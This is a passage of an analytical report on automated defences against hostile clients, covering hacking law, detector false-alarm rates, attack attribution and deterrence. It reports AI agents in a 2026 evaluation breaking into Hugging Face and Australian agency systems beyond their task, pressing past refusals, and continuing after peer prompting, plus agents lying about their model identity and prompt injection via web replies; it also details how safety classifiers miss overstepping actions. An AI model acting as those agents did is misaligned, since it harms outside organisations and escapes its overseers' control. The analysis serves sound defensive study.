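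The six definitions give different answers in this case. The agent's behavior would violate a list that forbids running commands on the server, and a specification that lets the reporting tool return only statistics. A profile of normal visitors would probably have flagged it too. The agent clearly lacked authorization to run the commands, but whether it lacked authorization to use the guest entrance is debatable. The incident was minor when judged by harm and innocent when judged by state of mind, since OpenAI had asked for a figure about skin medicines and nobody had told the agent to break in.

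Authorization is even less clear at two of the other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents reached. Agents found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool gives visitors' browsers the credentials they need to request data. A model made requests through the tool and received configuration details and operational logs. It is hard to say that a client exceeded its permission when the owner's software supplied the credentials. A defender who wants to use authorization as a trigger must first decide what each key permits and publish those permissions where clients can find them.

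The government's procedures had a built-in definition. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the procedures worked well for malicious activity but couldn't readily identify or handle an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel it was, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email.

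### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, defines offenses by both whether access was authorized and the person's state of mind. Its broadest offense covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information.

Courts have read the authorization part narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a license-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because his job entitled him to use the database, whatever his reason. The clerk who sells files she is allowed to read wouldn't be guilty of this offense either, though she might be guilty of others. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from web pages open to everyone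 probably isn't access "without authorization". A US defendant who used a guest entrance like the Medicare portal's could make a similar argument. In general, according to the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, a hacker has to bypass a security measure, and merely doing something odd with a computer isn't enough.

The mental element is harder to prove when an AI agent does the hacking. Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, prosecutors who allege access without authorization must be able to show that the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. Against a human intruder, they could cite the repeated refusals, since someone who keeps trying to get around a block presumably knows it is there. In the Medicare case, the agent met the refusals and nobody at OpenAI knew about them for nearly two months, so no single person both carried out the act and had the required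 knowledge.

Prosecutors can't solve this by charging the agent, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that an AI agent cannot itself violate the hacking law, although its user might, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). The law fits a criminal who tells an agent to steal records, because that person has the required intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) contrasts such attacks with the July break-in at Hugging Face, where apparently no malicious person started the attack and nobody directed it step by step. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect any criminal case over such an incident to face an extremely high burden. Even the hacking law's provisions on reckless damage require that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

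Australian law has much the same gap. Its Criminal Code makes it an offense to access restricted data without authorization, but only if the person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. An access control system must also protect the data, so the archived code matters in Australia too.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to hold AI companies liable under the existing hacking law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, explains that the difficulty arises because the law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. One alternative is to ask what precautions the developer took. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker quotes, compares the developer to a tiger owner who leaves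 the cage unlocked. The owner didn't mean the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, and AI companies can hardly claim they didn't know the risk after the summer of 2026.

Australia may write this idea into law. On November 10, its government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering mandatory reports of AI safety incidents and exploring a "failure to prevent" offense, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Depending on its wording, such an offense could let a court convict a careless developer without finding that anyone meant to break in.

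The guard can ignore state of mind more easily than a court can, provided that its response is mild. If a client keeps trying to open locked folders, the guard can refuse it access without establishing what anyone knew, because the refusal protects the records and punishes nobody. Wiping the client's computer is closer to a punishment, so the missing facts about knowledge and purpose matter a great deal.

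## Detection errors and the harm they cause

The guard will sometimes make mistakes in recognizing hostile behavior, even if everyone accepts the organization's definition of it. If hostile requests are rare, a very accurate guard may still raise more false alarms than genuine ones.

### The probability that an alarm is genuine

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that has a couple of dozen users and logs a million records of activity a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records would be hostile.

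Suppose a detector flags every hostile record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. On an average day it raises 20 genuine alarms and about 10 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are false.

To generalize, let *h* be the share of records that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile records that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless records that it flags. Out of *N* records, the detector raises *Nhd* genuine alarms and *N*(1 − *h*)*f* false ones. Dividing the genuine alarms by all the alarms gives the probability *p* that an alarm is genuine, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

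*p* = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The table keeps Axelsson's share of hostile records and varies the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless records flagged (*f*) | False alarms a day | Genuine share of alarms, if the detector catches every hostile record | Genuine share, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
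| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate, because harmless records outnumber hostile ones by about 50,000 to one. People often forget that ratio when they hear that a test is 99.9% accurate, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson doubted that staff would keep responding if half the alarms were false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would no longer trust a device that was wrong that often. An automatic countermeasure acts on every false alarm because there is no operator to start ignoring them.

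Axelsson's base rate is an assumption that depends on the unit he chose. The same network produces a million records a day but has only a couple of dozen users. A detector that judged each user once a day would have far fewer chances to be wrong.

### When acting on an alarm is worthwhile

A doubtful alarm may still justify a response if the response does little harm. Let *B* be the loss that acting averts if the client is hostile, and *C* the harm that acting does if the client is not. If the client is hostile with probability *p*, acting averts an expected loss of *pB* and does expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. It pays when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so acting pays only when

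*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that a theft from the records server would cost $100,000. Slowing the client gives staff time to stop some thefts, diversion prevents most of the loss, and a wipe might also destroy what the thief has already copied. With invented but plausible amounts for these benefits, and for the harm to the partner firm if the alarm is false, the thresholds are very different:

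| Response | Loss averted if hostile (*B*) | Harm if not (*C*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the client | $20,000 | $50 | 0.25% |
| Divert it to false records | $90,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Wipe its computer | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 91% |

An alarm with a two-thirds chance of being genuine justifies slowing or diverting the client, but not wiping its computer. If the chance is 2%, the alarm justifies only slowing the client.

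The rule compares each response with doing nothing, but the guard can also choose a milder response. Compared with diversion, a wipe prevents only $10,000 more in losses if the client is a thief, and does $990,000 more harm if it is not. The guard should therefore wipe a computer that it could have diverted only if the probability that the client is a thief is at least 99%. At Axelsson's base rate, even a detector that caught every hostile record could reach that threshold only if it raised no more than about one false alarm per five million harmless records.

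The harm from a mistake can also change from one hour to the next. A refusal usually does little harm, but Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive AI models hamper security teams responding to an attack. A refusal at that moment could let an intruder do much more damage.

### Correlated errors, repeated use and consent

The rule treats each alarm as independent, but one fault can set off many false alarms at once. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* describes how a widely used security product flagged ordinary search links. Users can manage without search links for a while, but if a faulty update made the guard wipe every client, the organization and its partners could lose all their systems at once and have no working machines left for repairs.

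Small risks also add up over repeated use. If the partner firm's work has a 0.1% chance each night of causing a wrongful wipe, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31% (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31). This assumes each night's risk is independent. If the cause is the partner's month-end accounting, the same error may recur every month.

Finally, the organization gains when the guard stops a thief, but the guard's mistakes harm the partner or the bystander. An organization that counts only its own losses will set *C* too low. Even if it counts everyone's losses correctly, a gain to itself doesn't entitle it to destroy a bystander's computer. The partner could accept the risk in a contract, in return for compensation, but the bystander has never dealt with the organization and has had no chance to agree.

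### The Patriot and the Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a US Army crew in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, almost fifteen years after a US warship mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter. The crew operated a Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem Air Base when the Patriot's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

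The Patriot had classified the aircraft mainly by its behavior. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the features the system analyzed: speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and the fact that the aircraft was flying in a pair. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the Patriot's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

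The system also checked identity. Military aircraft carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a radio challenge. The Tornado did not answer, and the Patriot's criteria treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile. The board concluded that the aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to obtain.

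The board named several other contributing factors, including the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route, and training that had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

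Coalition flights so outnumbered missile engagements that some mistake of this kind was likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. The roughly 60 Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board pointed out that with so many observations, even very unlikely failures could kill friendly crews.

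*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two were mistaken engagements of the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, which killed three airmen. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and wrongly fired on only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Even so, 18% of the US engagements were against friendly aircraft.

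The 82% success rate for all engagements also combines different kinds of alarm. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. The only time a US crew fired on a supposed anti-radiation missile, it hit the Tornado. A single case can't establish an error rate, but the crew could infer little about this kind of alarm from the overall rate.

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown the Patriot could misclassify targets, but that operators' training never covered this. The organization's culture instead emphasized "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and repairing the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war.

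### Error rates of deployed detectors

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a newer version on live traffic in December 2025, without letting it block anyone. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the false-positive rate could be slightly lower.

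Another Anthropic classifier checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for 10,000 actions from employees' real work. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second stage, which reasons about whatever the first stage flags, reduced this to 0.4%. However, in a separate set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share that got past the classifier from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

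If each action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a session of 25 actions has a nearly 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

Other filters make more mistakes. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a filter for AI models on real, harmless traffic. On average, these versions blocked between 3.7% and 5% of text queries, but at most 0.6% of queries that combined text with other media. An error rate measured on one kind of traffic may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another.

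The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports figures from company security teams on 16.9 million security alerts, about 73,000 of which came from the use of AI tools. Of the AI-tool alerts, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards turned off, and only 0.02%, or about 15, were real attacks. Coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored credentials and download software, and intruders often start the same way. The monthly number of AI-tool alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

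At 0.02%, and with the amounts invented for the records server, even slowing every flagged client would cost more than it saved. A security team could still use the alerts to find and fix the unsafe coding agents without taking any countermeasure against a client.

### Better detectors and staged responses

These error rates can fall. The published figures for Anthropic's weapons classifier went from 0.38% to 0.05%. Suppose these are false-positive rates, one query in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches every dangerous query. The improvement then raises the genuine share of its alarms from about 0.3% to 2%. That may well justify a refusal, since a wrongful refusal leaves one question unanswered and a correct one could keep weapons advice from a terrorist. To reach the 91% needed for a wipe, the false-positive rate would have to fall another 500-fold, to one in a million.

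A second check could provide much of that improvement. Suppose two checks both catch every hostile record, and each wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000. If their errors are independent, only one harmless record in a million fails both checks. At Axelsson's base rate, 95% of the remaining alarms are genuine, compared with 2% after a single check. But if both checks always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 2%.

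Cunningham and colleagues found that some pairs of checks have more independent errors than others. They combined a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe of the protected model's internal activity. The classifier and probe agreed less closely than two classifiers that both read the conversation, and combining them stopped more attacks.

On the records server, two checks that examine only a client's requests would probably both flag the security tester. A decoy key would add different evidence about most clients, although a tester or even a legitimate agent may use it. If someone has forged the requests, all the checks that rely on them may be wrong at once.

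The guard can also respond in stages. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes *waiting-time policies* as a compromise. Similarly, the guard could slow a client after the first alarm and divert it only if a second, different check also raises an alarm. During the delay, staff could call the partner firm. The Patriot crew had a harder choice, because waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

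When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program escalates to a person, or stops if nobody is available. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable" because each one usually requires only a single retry.

Asking a person to approve each wipe would help only if that person examined the evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Staff who had to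 confirm wipes would probably pay closer attention if the guard rarely asked, so the guard would need a low false-alarm rate even if a person made the final decision.

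## Tracing hostile behavior to the system responsible

Before confirming a wipe, a person has to check that the requests were hostile and that they came from the computer named in the order. Better detection helps only with the first check, so a guard that recognizes every theft without error could still wipe the wrong machine.

A countermeasure triggered by behavior can ignore who owns a computer, but the system it affects must still be the one that acted. This doesn't require knowing the system's name, owner or allegiance. Refusing the next request on the same connection meets the requirement because the refusal goes to the system that made the earlier requests. Sending a wipe command to an address may not, because the address could belong to a different system, just as a receipt dropped by a shoplifter could have someone else's address on it.

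### Levels of attribution

Attribution means tracing an act to whatever or whoever is responsible for it. An investigator can do this at five levels, and a correct answer at one level may be of little help in finding the answer at the next.

| Level | What it identifies | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the requests appear to come from | The server's own connection log | An attacker can forge or borrow an address |
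| Machine | The computer that sent them | Records from an internet provider or cloud company | The computer may be relaying someone else's traffic |
| Software | The program that composed them | Malware files, timing, writing style | Many people use the same program |
| Operator | Whoever set the program running | Account and payment records, logs on the operator's side | The account may be stolen |
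| Principal | Whoever the operator was working for | Contracts, private messages, intelligence, confessions | The operator may lie about the client |

The guard receives a network address with every request and can sometimes identify the software that sent it. Most of the other evidence is in other people's records, and getting them may take days or a court order.

Here is where each of the four clients of the records server leads:

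| Client | Address | Machine | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's agent | A rented or hijacked server | The same server | The thief | The thief, or a buyer |
| Security tester | The tester's | The tester's laptop | The tester | The organization that owns the records |
| Partner firm's agent | The partner's | The partner's computer | The partner | The partner, although an outsider wrote the instructions |
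| Forged requests | The bystander's | The attacker's | The attacker | The attacker, or a client |

The minimal identity claim fails only in the bystander's case. In the other cases, it establishes only that the guard has found the right machine. Tracing the tester's requests to their source would lead the organization back to itself. In the partner's case, an investigator could correctly identify the machine, the agent and the firm without finding the person who planted the instructions, because the evidence about that person is in a document on the partner's side.

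### Forged and relayed attacks

Putting a false address on a single internet message is about as easy as writing a false return address on an envelope, but keeping up a two-way exchange from that address is harder. Most services that exchange records use a protocol called TCP, which begins with a handshake. The client asks to connect, the server sends a hard-to-guess number to the address the client gave, and the client must reply with that number plus one. A forger elsewhere never receives the number and would have to guess it.

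Whoever forged the bystander's requests therefore needed access to the bystander's network. A hijacked office router would be enough, because the whole office shares the only address visible to the server. An attacker who only wants the guard to retaliate against someone may not need that access. If the guard counts hostile-looking messages that arrive without a handshake, the attacker can send a burst of them with the victim's address as the source.

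Attackers can also relay their traffic through computers they have rented or broken into. The address then correctly identifies the machine that sent the requests, but the machine's owner may know nothing about them.

In a 2014 interview with James Bamford in *Wired*, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, described a program in development called MonsterMind. It would scan internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack, block the attack and automatically fire back. Snowden objected that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The same objection applies to any automatic defense that strikes the apparent source of an attack. Snowden's account is the main public source on MonsterMind, so it is unclear what the program could do or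 whether anyone deployed it.

People have made the same mistake without automation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes attacks on US military networks in 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

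Evidence about software can also be false. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, listing the tools used to build it, and the record in this malware matched one from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the rest of the program needed newer tools than the record listed. Someone had copied the record in to frame Lazarus. According to American authorities, the attackers were from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and had also used North Korean internet addresses. A defender that checked the software against the address would have found that the two clues agreed and seemed independent, although the attackers had planted both.

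### Identifying an attacker's AI model

AI agents leave a newer kind of evidence, because they write a lot and each model writes a little differently. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues built honeypots that use this. They offer something an attacker wants, such as the keys for deploying software to electricity substations, but release it only after the attacker completes plausible paperwork.

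One trap won't open a session until the client names the AI model it runs on. It rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, which agents often give. It then requests an entry in an operator's log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The researchers break the text into sequences of two to five characters, give distinctive sequences more weight, and look for the known model whose average profile is closest.

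Two traps collected both the names agents declared and their writing style. Across 15 models, combining these identified the right model in at least 90% of runs on those traps. Most of that accuracy came from agents naming their model truthfully. Declared names alone were right in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the trap, whereas style alone was right in 36% to 54%.

Another trap identifies the *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. The trap exposes three credentials in different formats, because some harnesses hide certain formats from the model. It also delays a reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and records whether several requests arrive together or one at a time. In tests on four harnesses, fixed rules based on these clues identified the right one in 92% of runs.

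The researchers then told six models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. This method did better here than in the main test partly because the classifier had already seen every model, harness and task. The researchers also propose trusting a declared name only if they have a writing profile for that model, which raised the combined accuracy under deception from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models without a profile. An agent that claimed to be one of the 15 profiled models would get past this rule.

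Even a correct match identifies only the system that attacked, not who sent it. Thousands of customers may run the same model in the same harness, and the thief, the tester and the partner could all be among them. The guard might learn more from a mismatch. If the bystander's office has only used one model, and the forged requests read like another's, staff have reason to doubt that the key's owner sent them. To collect this evidence, the guard would have to make clients write something, such as a reason for each bulk export.

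### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how long attribution can take even when the source is willing to help. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI system working through many short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and used an AI model of its own to reconstruct them in hours. It still didn't know which model had attacked or who was running it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

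Much of the trail led to uninvolved people. The agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. They had also taken over an application that the cloud company Modal hosted for one of its customers. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which describes the application as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". According to Modal, the application was designed to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, and its public entrance required no login. OpenAI (2026) later counted four outside accounts that the agents had used on four services. If Hugging Face had automatically wiped the visible source, it would have destroyed an uninvolved customer's application.

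OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to stop the agents. On June 27, an alert about unusual scanning led them to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI read about the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

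Two days later, a separate alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have proved little, since the agents had also left traces of several other parties' systems.

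Tracing the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's models took nine days from the first break-in and depended on two companies comparing private records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In the Medicare case, nearly twelve weeks passed before OpenAI emailed the affected agency, which a criminal would have had no reason to do.

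### Responsibility without an order

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that nobody ordered the attack. The company had given its models difficult exercises in exploiting software, and they searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

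Blaming the software is complicated because more than one model was involved, and agents running the same model made different choices. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board, where some read about the break-in and refused to join. One wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Another worried that attacking an outside company was beyond its task, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO", which was something like an order.

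The instructions and harness also affected behavior. In OpenAI's later tests for a tendency to compromise infrastructure, the ones it uses in ChatGPT could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. A countermeasure against every client that writes like GPT-5.6 Sol would have mostly hit OpenAI's ordinary customers.

OpenAI is the best candidate for both operator and principal. It chose the exercises, ran the models with reduced safeguards and could have stopped them in June. It has acknowledged that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and nothing in the published record contradicts him. OpenAI is responsible for taking a risk and controlling it badly rather than for ordering an attack, but the guard's logs would look the same in either case.

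### Innocent threats

Whether a defender may harm a machine whose owner meant no harm is partly a moral question, and philosophers have studied a version of it involving people. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a villain pushing a man off a cliff toward someone sunbathing below. The man will crush the sunbather to death unless the sunbather moves an awning, which will deflect the man and kill him. The falling man is an *innocent threat* because he endangers someone through no choice or fault of his own.

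Thomson thinks the sunbather may move the awning. The falling man would otherwise violate the sunbather's right not to be killed, and she holds that a person can violate a right without being at fault. She doesn't think the sunbather may kill a bystander who poses no threat.

Jeff McMahan disagrees about the falling man. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), he argues that people become liable to defensive harm only if they are morally responsible for the threat. He holds that a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian is liable, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small but known risk to others. But he holds that a man about to press a button on his phone, unaware that someone has rigged it to set off a bomb, isn't liable, because he had no reason to expect any danger.

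On Thomson's view, the guard could defend the records against the partner firm's computer because that computer is copying them. On McMahan's view, it matters what the firm could have foreseen. A firm that runs an AI agent in 2026 can easily learn about prompt injection, so it is more like the driver. If the attacker had used a flaw that nobody knew about, the firm would be more like the man with the phone. Modal's customer took a foreseeable risk by running strangers' code without requiring a login. OpenAI is more responsible than either because it was testing models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. McMahan's test doesn't require anyone to have intended the attack.

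Both views protect the bystander, who did nothing and whose computer poses no threat. But the guard would need more than a network address to apply either view. Thomson's requires finding the machine that poses the threat. McMahan's also requires establishing what the machine's owner knew or should have known, which usually means identifying the operator.

These arguments are about saving a life, which matters more than saving records. McMahan's approach also allows less harm to people who are only slightly responsible, so the partner might be liable to a night's delay but not to the loss of all its files.

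### Deterrence with imperfect attribution

Retaliation that sometimes hits the wrong party might still be worthwhile if it discourages future attacks. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force software from US military networks. The United States didn't retaliate, which Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes to the difficulty of identifying the attackers.

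Baliga and colleagues model one defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees a signal, such as an address or a style of code, and then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can make three mistakes. It can miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its nuclear equipment. It can blame the wrong attacker, as in the 1998 case. Or it can see an attack where there was none, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it warned the FBI of an apparent Russian intrusion that was really a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch.

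Let *x* be an attacker's gain from an attack, on a scale where suffering retaliation costs 1. Let *R*₁ be its chance of suffering retaliation if it attacks, and *R*₀ its chance if nobody does. Attacking pays when

*x* > *R*₁ − *R*₀

False alarms raise *R*₀ and so weaken deterrence, because an attacker that may be punished anyway has less to lose.

The defender gains *y* by retaliating against a guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. It follows the same rule that the guard used for alarms and retaliates only if the probability that the suspect is guilty is above 1 − *y*.

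A suspect's probability of guilt depends on how active the other suspects are. Suppose the defender retaliates only when it is at least 60% confident who attacked, and a certain clue appears after 90% of attacks by country B and 30% of attacks by country A. If both attack equally often, B is responsible for 75% of the attacks that leave this clue (0.9/1.2), so the defender retaliates against B. If A becomes four times as active as B, B's share falls to about 43% (0.9/2.1), and the defender does not retaliate against B. B can then attack more often, which makes A look less suspicious. Baliga and colleagues show that this process still leads to a single equilibrium, but one in which everyone attacks more.

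This gives attackers a reason to make their attacks look like the work of more likely suspects, as the GRU did with North Korea. In an extension of the model, attackers gain most by imitating those that attack often and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. An automatic defender that responds fastest to a well-known enemy's methods therefore gives other attackers more reason to copy them.

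In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does replacing a wrong identification with no identification. Other improvements in attribution can weaken it. Suppose a clue appears only after country A's attacks, so the defender retaliates against A whenever it sees the clue. A new sensor then detects previously unnoticed attacks by country B, which leave the same clue. If both countries attack equally often, each is now only 50% likely to be guilty. The defender retaliates against neither, and A can attack more freely until its own activity makes it the obvious suspect again.

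Seeking more certainty can backfire too. Suppose that of 20 attacks that leave a certain clue, country A is responsible for 14 and other countries for six. The clue therefore gives the defender 70% confidence that A is responsible, which is enough for it to retaliate against A every time. A new forensic test then confirms half of A's attacks and never wrongly confirms one. In the 13 cases without confirmation, A is responsible for seven, or 54%, which is too low for the defender to retaliate. The test prevents six wrongful strikes, but A now gets away with half its attacks.

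A defender can avoid some of this hesitation by committing to a policy in advance, which an automatic countermeasure does by design. However, Baliga and colleagues find that the best policy does not increase retaliation after every signal. The defender may do better to hold back after especially ambiguous attacks and concentrate retaliation on adversaries that are easy to identify or that respond strongly to punishment. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that a heavy response to every cyberattack "risks retaliation against the wrong party" and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

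The model also assumes that attackers weigh their gains against the chance of punishment. At Hugging Face, many of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and this didn't improve their scores. A threat of retaliation could have influenced OpenAI's decisions about safeguards before the test began, but there is no evidence that it would have influenced the agents.

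## Countermeasures confined to the attacker's own connection

Defenders who can neither deter nor identify attackers still control what they send back. The guard on the records server can refuse a suspicious request, leave it unanswered for a long time, or return an invented record. Such a response has a *channel-confined effect*, meaning it reaches only the connection the attacker is using.

The case for behavioral triggers is strongest when the countermeasure's effect travels only in replies to a client's requests, because it then can't reach anyone who isn't making requests. Even if an attacker uses a hijacked office router to make requests appear to come from a bystander, a fabricated record sent in reply goes back to the attacker. Premise 3, that the effect falls on the system that behaved that way, is therefore true by design, and premise 4, that the effect stops there, is much easier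 to satisfy.

This restriction is partly built in. A thief who stole a program that stalls clients couldn't use it against the partner firm unless the partner's computer contacted the thief's.

AI agents weaken this protection, since a reply can contain a prompt injection. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a malicious website that recognizes AI agents and sends them hidden instructions, while human visitors see a harmless page. The instructions can make an agent leak data or run malware. An effect sent in a reply is therefore confined only if the reply does no damage once it arrives.

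### Refusing and stalling

A refusal does the least harm to innocent clients, because the partner firm sees at once that something is wrong and can call the organization. But a thief also sees the refusal. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that blocking malicious bots can alert their operators, who then change their approach. A thief could also find the guard's threshold by slowing down until the requests succeed.

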